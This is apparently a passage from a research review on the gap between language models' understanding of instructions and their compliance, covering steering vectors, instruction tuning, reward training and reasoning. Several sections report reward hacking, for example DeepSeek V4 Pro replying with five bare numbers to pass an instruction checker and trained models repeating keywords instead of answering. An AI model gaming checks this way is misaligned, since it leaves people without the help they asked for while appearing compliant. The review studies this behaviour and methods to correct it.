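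The formula also suggests that researchers could find out by measuring how much steering the model needs for 50% compliance with and without the instruction in the prompt. In the example, the model needs a strength of 1 with sixteen examples and 3 with none, and the difference measures what the prompt contributed. An earlier result also suggests that the prompt contributes, because the constant push that Heyman and Vandeputte applied to Phi-3 improved compliance when the prompt contained the instruction but did nothing by itself.

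Researchers also need to compare steering with better prompts. If an explicit instruction works as well as the vector, as it nearly did in Kwon's experiment, the original wording may have been too weak or vague. In that case, the model could have failed to understand what the person wanted, and steering would fix that just as effectively as it would fix a failure to act.

### Does the vector bring its own signal?

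Some vectors clearly supply something that the prompt lacks. Stolfo and colleagues' format vectors raised compliance even after the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt. It is much harder to show that a vector supplied nothing new in a particular experiment.

Shih and colleagues showed a model using an edited activation. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves between eight states and write down the state after each move. They then changed one part of the current state in the activations but left the written text as it was. If the model computes from this activation, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit merely promoted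 one particular answer.

Ordinary steering did not behave like this in the tense and translation tasks. At the layer where Shih and colleagues steered, the activations for the correctly ordered and shuffled prompts differed only slightly. The steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between them in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vector to match that difference, its effect fell from 0.54 to 0.01 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.02 in Llama. Copying the activation from the correctly ordered prompt into that layer alone also had almost no effect.

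The vectors therefore did not work by restoring the activation the model would have had with a clear prompt. Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model, chosen because steering worked well on it. The information from the correct prompt may also have been spread over several layers or tokens, which would explain why copying a single activation failed.

Training a vector to have a large effect creates a related problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn which part of an activation to copy from one run into another. They divided the difference between the two activations into perpendicular parts and proved that, for small changes, the effects add up:

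effect of the whole = effect of one part + effect of the rest

If copying the whole activation moves the output by 1, and one part of it accounts for a move of 3, the rest must account for −2. Training that rewards large effects will pick out the first part and leave out the part that opposes it. On film reviews, a single learned direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend using the whole activation as the reference because copying it involves no training.

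An intervention may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying part of an activation can change the output as expected by switching on a dormant pathway, even when the copied part normally has no influence on the output. Other researchers dispute one of the paper's examples. If such a route explains a successful intervention, we learn little from the improvement about why the original reply failed.

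Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, add that many different vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the output. If a vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding v₀ changes the direction of the steering vector but not what the model writes. A vector's success therefore does not show that it is the model's representation of an instruction. In the most extreme case reported, two vectors for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but led to similar scores. This case is less convincing than the mathematics, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

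*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) is more favourable to the argument. It claims that no steering method can work at a layer where the model does not yet represent the concept. If this is right, successful steering towards French shows that the model represents French at that layer. But the model could represent French without having registered that *this* prompt asked for it, and only registering the request would amount to understanding the instruction.

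### Preparing to act

*Where Steering Signals Come From* offers a clue about what steering vectors contain by testing whether they could make three models mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse a request or write readable nonsense. Vectors from the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer, succeeded in 47.6% of cases on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over the text of answers that already showed the behaviour. These figures are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

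The same pattern appeared with tasks such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors taken from just before the answer "small" steered far better than vectors taken from text that included it. If steering depended on recognising the behaviour, text that displays the behaviour should have been a good source of vectors.

Averaging over both the prompt and the answer worked nearly as well as using the last token of the prompt, with 42.6% success. The researchers' explanation is that a model writing in a given style is also preparing to continue in it. To test this, they removed the part of each vector that pointed in a direction u, which they had computed from moments just before the behaviour:

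v′ = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²)u

Success fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma-2-9B, from 53% to 33% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of what made these vectors effective therefore overlapped with preparation for the behaviour.

This suggests that steering works on preparation to act more than on comprehension. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model has also just finished reading the request at the last token of the prompt, so the activation there may contain both. But if this interpretation is right, the first and third premises of the argument concern different things, because the probe detects what the request is, while the vector pushes the model towards carrying it out. Cheng and colleagues' finding that the directions for needing a tool and for calling one were nearly perpendicular would fit this interpretation.

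### Recovering from steering

A model sometimes returns to a request while it is still being steered away from it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began with instructions for standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. It recovered like this in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, and four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted an answer in 7,892 trials.

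Here steering causes the failure instead of repairing it. When the model recovers, the request was evidently still available while the model was ignoring it. The model need not have represented the request throughout the reply, because the request remains in the prompt and attention can retrieve it at any point.

The restart doesn't require the model to detect the steering either. McKenzie and colleagues gave the model the same off-topic openings with steering switched off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. The model's own irrelevant text was therefore enough to trigger a restart.

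Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of the steered text at 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after a relevant passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction of the same length. Recent relevant text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, while switching off comparable random features did not reduce recoveries.

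McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant topics, so we don't know whether models also resist vectors that would help them follow an instruction. That possibility is another reason not to conclude too much from failed steering, since a model might use the information a vector represents and still counteract the steering.

### The conclusion that survives

If adding a vector improves compliance on new prompts more than adding random or unrelated vectors does, and the replies remain good answers, the model had the skill to comply, so its original failure must have another cause. A well-controlled probe can also show that information about the instruction was present when the model failed. Together, these findings make it plausible that the model failed to act on that information, but they don't show that the improvement came from using it.

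To make that connection, researchers would have to show that the effect depends on what the model registered. The same intervention should do much less when the prompt contains no such instruction, and it should not override an opposite instruction. Kwon's vector often overrode requests for criticism. Li and colleagues' patching in Qwen3-14B was more selective, but the transplanted activation came from a prompt that stated the requirement outright, so the activation itself may have supplied part of the signal.

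Direct questions, such as those Kariyappa and Suh asked Gemma-4-31B, are better evidence than a successful intervention that a model can understand an instruction it breaks, because asking them doesn't require altering the model's activations.

Most of the probing and steering experiments use open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. The exceptions are two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and both complicate the argument. In one, the most readable direction was not the most effective, and the other sometimes recovered from steering. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a study of Llama 2 in which steering became less effective as the models grew.

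## Why does instruction tuning leave the gap open?

Instruction tuning greatly improves compliance, but developers reward exact compliance only for a limited range of instructions. When researchers reward it directly, models also get better at unfamiliar kinds of instruction, but they still fail on about half of these and often answer the underlying request less well. Training examples in which the instruction is redundant probably contribute to the gap too, though the best evidence comes from robots. The idea that the training signal is too thin rests mostly on arithmetic. There is good evidence that tuning mainly redirects abilities from pretraining, but this doesn't explain why the redirection is incomplete.

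### Learning from examples and from rewards

In imitation training, developers supply a prompt x, which contains the request and any instructions, and a good reply of T tokens. The model predicts each token yₜ from the prompt and the earlier tokens of that reply. Training tries to reduce the loss

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If a reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.34. Each token has the same weight in this average, whether or not it matters for the instruction.

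Reward training scores whole replies. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. The update depends on how the score rᵢ of a reply compares with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the average score and s measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose three of eight replies comply and score 1, while the other five score 0. The average is 0.375, so A is positive for the three and negative for the five. Training makes every token in the three compliant replies more likely and every token in the other five less likely, including tokens unrelated to the instruction.

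If all eight replies get the same score, the model learns nothing from the prompt. When a model follows an instruction 98% of the time, all eight replies will comply about 85% of the time. The model therefore learns less from rewards as failures become rarer, which may be one reason the last few persist.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from whole replies. It trains on pairs of replies, making the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

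### Is the training signal too thin?

Sometimes only a few tokens in an example reply depend on the instruction. Suppose a 500-token reply contains five such tokens, perhaps in a closing sentence that the prompt requires. Only 1% of the terms in the loss then train the model to follow the instruction.

That figure exaggerates the problem, because a token adds more to the loss when the model gives it a lower probability. If the model gives each of the five tokens a probability of 1% and each of the others 90%, the five account for about 31% of the loss. They can affect training much more than their number suggests, at least until the model starts to give them higher probabilities.

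A ban is harder to learn from examples, because the only evidence for it is a word that never appears. As a second illustration, suppose that a banned habit slips out with a probability of 0.001 at each token. The share of 500-token replies without a slip is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so 39% of replies break the instruction. To keep 99% of replies clean, the model would have to cut the probability to about 0.00002. This would lower the average loss by only about 0.001, so imitation puts very little pressure on the habit. Both illustrations use invented numbers, and real habits tend to appear at particular points in a reply instead of being equally likely everywhere.

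If a weak training signal were the main cause, rewards should work better than imitation, because a single slip can lose a reply its whole reward. Rewarding compliance helps a great deal, but researchers usually change the training data at the same time. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO and DPO in a more controlled way, using the same prompts and programs to check the replies. Starting from a model with only imitation training, GRPO reached 85.8% on IFEval and DPO reached 76.9%. On IFBench, a harder test, they scored 28.6% and 25.2%.

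GRPO and DPO both train on judgments of whole replies, so comparing them doesn't test whether whole-reply signals work better than imitation. One difference is that GRPO uses the model's own replies, whereas the DPO pairs came from five other models. Training a model on its own mistakes may therefore also matter.

In the same experiment, the five models satisfied every instruction in only 6% to 26% of their replies. Of the prompts they got completely right, 54% had one instruction and only 2% had five. Developers who collect example replies from existing models will therefore find few that show how to satisfy many instructions at once.

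Reward training also affects the start of a reply more than the rest. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) rewarded two Qwen models for following instructions and compared their predictions with those of the original models. On prompts from IFEval and IFBench, the predictions differed 13 to 46 times as much at the first token of the reply as further in. A better opening helps a model follow an instruction to answer in French, but it may do little to help the model obey a ban that still applies 400 tokens later.

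A direct test of the thin-signal explanation would be to train on the same examples but give more weight to the tokens that depend on the instruction. If compliance rose substantially, the thin signal would be part of the problem.

### Learning the task without the instruction

An instruction is redundant if something else already predicts the right output, as the camera image can for the robot models described earlier. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measured how much the scene leaves open:

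H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that take place in scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. H is 0 if every scene has only one task, which makes the instruction redundant, and 4 bits if every scene has 16 equally common tasks. For LIBERO, a widely used group of robot benchmarks, H is 0.88 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

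If redundancy causes failures, models should behave much the same when only the instruction changes. They should also improve when trained on data that pairs the same scene with different instructions.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the first prediction on driving models. Each model was given pairs of instructions that were both safe and possible from the same starting situation, such as turning left and going straight at one junction. A car that always turned left would succeed on half of these instructions but never on both in a pair. In the main simulation, six systems attempted 64 pairs in three wordings each, and in 93.2% of the successful runs, the system failed the other instruction in the pair.

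Much of that percentage reflects how rarely the systems succeeded. The best of the six, LMDrive, carried out 12.2% of individual instructions. If success on one instruction in a pair were independent of success on the other, about 91% of the six systems' successes would still be paired with a failure.

A test on recorded driving scenes is better evidence for the redundancy explanation, which predicts that changing the instruction will barely change the plan. Across 441 pairs of instructions, the reference routes for the two instructions in a pair were almost 4 metres apart on average, while the routes that four models planned were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart.

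This doesn't show that redundant training data caused the failures. You et al. call that a plausible explanation, but note that a model may also be able to tell two instructions apart and still be unable to carry out one of them. The best evidence on the cause is the earlier comparison of robot models, in which training on demonstrations with the same cups but different instructions improved compliance.

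SimLingo, a driving model whose training data include alternative instructions for the same scene, offers only weak support. It completed two of 192 pairs in the main simulation, the same number as Alpamayo 1.5. In a second set of tests, which used reconstructed real scenes, it completed one of 30 pairs, while the other seven systems completed none.

Redundancy may also affect which words a model uses. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) altered the instructions in recordings from LIBERO and measured how much this changed the movements that two robot models predicted. Replacing a word with a more general one or naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had a large effect. The image often shows which object to pick up, but it may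 not show whether the robot should use the left or the right plate. The experiment compared the predictions with the original movements, so it shows which words affected the predictions but not whether the models understood them.

Guo and colleagues removed most of the redundancy by building training scenes with up to 16 possible tasks, which raised H to 3.78 bits. They then tested nine robot models on four groups of tasks, scoring whether a model attempted the right thing separately from whether it physically succeeded. The model with the best average, π0.5, scored between 84% and 100% for attempting the right thing under familiar conditions. Its scores fell to between 34% and 78% when they swapped the objects' positions, and to between 30% and 58% when they combined familiar words in new ways.

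π0.5's average over all the tests fell from 55.7% to 12.3% when the instruction was empty, so the model was using the words. But making language necessary did not teach it to handle new combinations reliably. Guo and colleagues think the models treat instructions as shallow labels for familiar tasks.

In many of these failures, the models had not understood the scene, so they are not examples of a gap between understanding and acting. The part of π0.5 that processes images and language correctly answered only three of 20 questions about objects, colours and positions, even after training on the tasks. About half of the attempts corresponding to those three questions still failed. That is closer to such a gap, but three questions are very little evidence.

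Better comprehension did not solve the problem either. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 of the 20 questions, but a robot model built on it scored between 6% and 31% under the changed conditions, below π0.5 on the same tasks. The two robot models differ in other ways, including how they generate movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of comprehension.

Chat models usually have no camera image, but imitation can make their instructions redundant in another way. During tuning, the model predicts each token yₜ from the instruction and the correct reply up to that point. After a paragraph in lower case, it can predict more lower case without using the instruction. It can't do the same for an instruction to end with a particular sentence, because the earlier text gives no hint of the ending. If this redundancy matters, tuning should teach models more about how to begin a compliant reply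 than about instructions that apply later. The robot and driving studies can't test this.

### Does tuning add new abilities?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues introduced LIMA, a model tuned on only 1,000 examples. They argued that models learn nearly all of their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches them which format to use when interacting with people. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Xuansheng Wu and colleagues found the same year that tuning makes models pay more attention to the words of the instruction, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

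If the hypothesis is right, a small adjustment should be enough to make an untuned "base" model follow instructions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, for a model with weights θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches δ using θ

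The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the shortest one exactly, so the researchers tried many programs and kept the best.

The base version of Olmo3-7B reached its highest score on IFEval, 68.5%, with a program of about 3 megabytes, whereas an untrained copy never scored above 26.6%. After full instruction tuning, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the score. These results support the hypothesis, because pretraining made a high score possible and tuning made it reachable with a much shorter program.

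Tuning also raised the highest score, from 49.6% to 70.5% for SmolLM3, so either tuning added something or the researchers missed better programs for the base model. The tuning data also included training data for IFEval, which may have helped both models on this particular test.

Critics of the hypothesis have shown that performance often keeps improving with more tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program can reach a high score even if the highest possible score requires much more information. Some abilities may also depend more on tuning than others. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what tuning changes is style, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

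The hypothesis also predicts that a tuned model will mostly choose among words that the base model already considered likely. Wei and colleagues found this for reward training. At the positions where training had changed the predictions most, between 89% and 99% of the trained model's first choices were already among the base model's top three.

The one clear exception was how models trained to follow instructions began their answers to maths problems. Their first choice typically ranked about 15th or lower in the base model, with an average probability below 2%. Reward training can therefore make a rare opening the usual one.

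Wei and colleagues also trained a base Qwen3-8B model only on maths problems, with no reward for following instructions. Its average success on IFEval still rose by 6.5 percentage points, which suggests that it had some unused ability to follow instructions. But the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The model now succeeded or failed consistently on more prompts, and it cannot learn from a prompt in later reward training if every attempt fails.

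Stolfo and colleagues computed steering vectors for format instructions in the tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and added them to the base versions. This improved compliance in both base models, with and without a written instruction. In Gemma-2-2B, the tuned model's vectors worked better than the base model's own.

The base model could therefore respond to a signal it did not produce as effectively itself. This suggests that tuning strengthens the signal to comply more than it builds the ability to act on it, which would fit Kwon's finding that base models already register people's wishes. But the evidence covers only two models from one family, and a successful vector may supply something the base model would never have computed.

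Even if tuning mainly redirects existing abilities, developers still need to find out why it does so in some situations and not others. The range of instructions in the training data and the choice of rewards are more likely to explain that.

### Rewards for approval and for compliance

Developers often train models by rewarding replies that people or judge models prefer. These judges can prefer a fluent, helpful reply even if it breaks a small formatting rule. If this is why the gap remains, training on general preferences should improve compliance only slightly, while rewards from a program that checks whether replies follow the instructions should improve it a lot.

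Pyatkin and colleagues used checkable rewards to train Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on prompts that combined ordinary requests with the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval and 29 new kinds. They then tested it on the 58 other kinds in IFBench. The table also shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model rates the general quality of replies.

| Training | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2 |
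|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same, then checkable rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, then checkable rewards plus a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Compliance and general preference clearly competed in this experiment. Checkable rewards improved compliance the most, as the explanation predicts, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third. Adding a reward for general preference recovered most of that loss but erased three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

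Preference training had already raised IFEval scores by 8.3 points, though, so approval and compliance don't always conflict. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides stronger evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a judge model's preferences, without any program to check compliance, did as well on IFEval as a version trained with checkable rewards. Some prompts contained explicit constraints, which the judge could take into account when rating how well each reply served the request. Approval can evidently teach compliance if the judge detects when a reply breaks an instruction.

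In the 70-billion-parameter version, preference training came after training with checkable rewards. It changed the IFEval score by no more than a point, while the average reply grew from 253 to 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4. The loss of quality in Tülu was therefore not an inevitable result of high compliance, at least on IFEval.

### Unfamiliar kinds of instruction

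If tuning covers too few kinds of instruction, models should comply less often with kinds missing from the training data. In 2025, small models could score above 80% on IFEval, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, which tests different kinds. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval. IFBench's instructions are also harder, so lack of skill must explain part of the difference.

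The benefit of training with checkable rewards carried over only partly to unfamiliar instructions. Scores rose by 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench, but the model had much more room to improve on IFBench, so failures fell by 59% on IFEval and 26% on IFBench. IFBench's instructions also weren't completely unrelated to the training, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose their 29 new kinds of instruction to teach basic skills, such as counting and copying, that IFBench requires.

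Smaller experiments show the same partial transfer. In *VerIF* (2025), training on five types of constraint improved performance on most types of instruction in IFEval, with larger gains on the types covered in training. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the details of an instruction also matter. A model they trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

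Checkable rewards also miss part of what people ask for, because the programs check whether a reply follows the instruction but not whether it answers the request. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models, asked to solve a maths problem while using certain keywords, wrote the keywords over and over instead of solving the problem.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a much larger model. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a good explanation, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which IFBench counts as a success.

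Yoon and colleagues then trained small models in five configurations with checkable rewards. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. Instructions about individual words showed the largest rise in compliance and the largest fall in quality, and replies to them became much shorter. Part of the gain in compliance may therefore come from writing less.

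The benefits did not reliably extend to three broader benchmarks, which measure both compliance and answer quality. On these, the trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

To protect the quality of the answer, Yoon and colleagues developed a method called CALIF. It calculates how likely the original model considers a reply when the prompt contains only the request:

ℓ(y) = (1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

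This is the imitation loss with the sign reversed and the instructions left out of the prompt. A reply that ignores the request will usually have a low ℓ. CALIF compares ℓ with the values for two replies that the original model wrote before training, one with the instructions in its prompt (ℓ₀) and one without them (ℓ₁). The reward is then

- the score for compliance alone, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- the score for compliance plus a bonus of 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the reply satisfies at least one instruction
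- zero, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

The upper limit prevents another way of exploiting the reward. When the bonus simply increased with ℓ, one model's average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Much of the text was repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.6, and the trained models beat the originals in 40 of 45 comparisons on the other benchmarks. Much of the earlier drop in quality was therefore avoidable, even though some instructions make a good answer harder to write. But compliance on IFBench rose only to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as the one from checkable rewards alone. Some of that larger gain may come from replies like DeepSeek's five numbers, which satisfy the program but are no use to the person who asked.

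## Does reasoning before answering close the gap?

Reasoning before answering narrows the gap on some tasks, especially those that require counting or planning. But a model can still reason correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from that reasoning. For simple rules about format or wording, reasoning has often lowered compliance, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points in older models and usually by a few points or less in newer ones.

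Reasoning before answering should help for two reasons. A model that repeats an instruction such as "no commas" at the end of its reasoning places it just before the reply. It can also write a draft, check it against the instruction and correct it, which a model that answers immediately can't do. But neither benefit is guaranteed. Some of the failures that Kariyappa and Suh examined came from reasoning that left out the instruction, and long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the reply.

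### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether reasoning makes a model's actions match its beliefs. GPT-OSS-20B moved around a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text and had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions and also made the model choose a move from the same prompts without reasoning.

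To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability q(s) to every possible state s. To estimate values, the researchers worked backwards from the model's choices, giving each state a value g so that the moves it chose tended to lead to states with higher values. The expected value of a move a is then

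E(a) = Σₛ q(s) × g(state that a leads to from s)

and the belief-action gap is the value lost by the chosen move compared with the best one:

R = max E(a) − E(chosen move)

Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the model is in one cell and a 30% chance that it is in another. Moving up leads to a state worth 5 from the first cell and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 3.8. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from the first cell and 4 from the second, so its expected value is 2.6. If the model moves right, the gap is 1.2. If it moves up, the gap is 0, even if it is really in the second cell and should have moved right, because the gap measures only whether the move fits the belief.

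Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The decoded belief about the model's position became less certain, so the improvement did not appear to come from a clearer picture of where it was. The entropy of this belief, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rose from 1.49 to 2.09. On states outside the probe's training data, the most likely position was exactly right in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The model had not necessarily lost track of its position, since the grid was still in the prompt. The probe read the last few tokens of the reasoning, which may contain more information about the move and less about the map.

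The estimated values are the weakest part of the measurement. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made with it. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time. If the values barely predict what the model does, a large gap may mean that the values are wrong, not that the model acted against its beliefs. Reasoning may therefore have reduced the measured gap partly by making the moves easier to predict.

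Okcu and colleagues also found three decisions in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate question about whether the way was blocked. These cases don't depend on the estimated values, but there are only three, and the separate question drew the model's attention to the wall.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

The researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced the model to choose a move. It typically settled on its final move about halfway through. The model rarely switched moves because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. In a smaller set of decisions, its preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its answers about its surroundings changed in only 14 of those cases. Reasoning can also lead a model away from a good move even when it has the facts right. In 66 of the 161 switches from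 a best move to a worse one, all six of the model's answers remained correct.

The reasoning text strongly influenced the move. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning and only 13% to 17% to the move that matched the prompt. When they added a single sentence saying that the second most likely move was correct, the model switched to that move in every case where its probability for its final choice had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases.

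Editing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens had much less effect. A classifier could read from these activations how decided the model was, but steering them towards a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations at one layer with those from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

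In this experiment, changing the reasoning text gave far more control over the model than changing its activations did. This is the opposite of what people usually hope for from steering, which is attractive because written instructions are unreliable and changing activations seems more direct. The comparison isn't equal, though, because the text transplants replaced all the reasoning up to that point, while the activation edits left most of it in place for the model to use. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering direction known to work in this model, so other edits might do better.

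A few lines of irrelevant reasoning can evidently outweigh both the information in the prompt and an instruction to ignore them. When the researchers explicitly told the model to disregard the transplanted reasoning, its move changed in only 5.8% of cases, and changed to the intended one in 1.0%. The model had to answer immediately, so it could not reason again from the correct grid.

### Calculating the right choice and taking another

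*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested a case in which the model's reasoning contained the right answer. Gemma 2 27B had 50 turns to earn as much as possible by pressing buttons with unknown average rewards. The prompt told it to use UCB, an algorithm that scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them.

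In 87% of decisions, the model's calculation gave the right button the highest score. Yet even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time and the one with the highest score only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%, perhaps because it is a share of a different total.) The prompt told the model to act on its calculation, so the model failed to follow an instruction as well as making a bad decision. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, because the model only had to pick the largest number from a short list.

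The model's preference for familiar options probably outweighed its calculation. When the researchers had the model try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, rewarding reasoning that led to higher payouts. Both models earned more, and the share of available buttons that the 2B version tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised that share from 50% to 70%. Written reasoning was important to the improvement, because a 2B model trained without it barely matched an untrained one that reasoned.

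These results show that training improved the models' play, but they don't show that it made the models follow their own calculations more often. Schmied and colleagues measured the mismatch in the 27B model and trained only the smaller ones. Higher rewards could also come from better calculations or from a general habit of exploring.

Another approach is to train a model to plan first and then follow the plan. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for small models that search scientific papers. It describes agents that correctly conclude that an answer is in another section but then repeat the same search. The method rewards the plan and the final answer separately. In a 3B model, it improved a combined score for accuracy and efficiency by 4.9% over a standard reinforcement learning method, but accuracy alone by only 0.5%.

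### Deciding whether a question makes sense

A model may also need to decide what kind of reply to give before it starts answering. For *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues collected more than 15,000 science questions with false premises, contradictions or missing information. They tested four models on 1,000 of these questions with three prompts. The first only asked for an answer, the second also told the model to explain any problem that prevented an answer, and the third asked whether the question had a problem.

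| Problem recognised (%) | Asked to answer | Asked to answer or explain the problem | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

In one question, some decks contain 543 club cards, and Jake holds 561 of them and returns 111. GPT-4 did the arithmetic and answered 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake could not hold more clubs than the decks contained.

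The researchers examined 646 questions where GPT-4 noticed the flaw in the question only when asked about it. In about 35% of cases, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense, and in about 12% it seemed biased toward giving a helpful-looking answer rather than an objection.

The first prompt doesn't ask the model to check the question, so answering it breaks no instruction. The second prompt asks the model to explain any problem, so the difference between 40.1% and 95.0% for Qwen is closer to the gap between understanding and acting. But all the test questions were flawed, so a model that tends to say "yes" when asked about a problem will look better at finding flaws than it is.

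To connect checking with answering, Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen to start each reply with a token that selects one of two modes, checking the question or answering it. The training examples came from Qwen itself. The loss for a reply with N further tokens was

L = L(mode) + (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ

The mode token here has as much weight as all the other tokens in the reply together, whereas in ordinary training it would account for about 0.2% of the terms in the average for a 500-token reply. After training, Qwen recognised 67.8% of the flawed questions with the plain prompt, up from 10.8%, while its score on GPQA, a difficult science test, stayed at about 34%.

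The researchers also trained a version with the ordinary loss, and it did worse. This supports the idea that a thin training signal is part of why the gap persists, but the support is limited because the new loss made a larger difference on ordinary benchmarks than on flawed questions.

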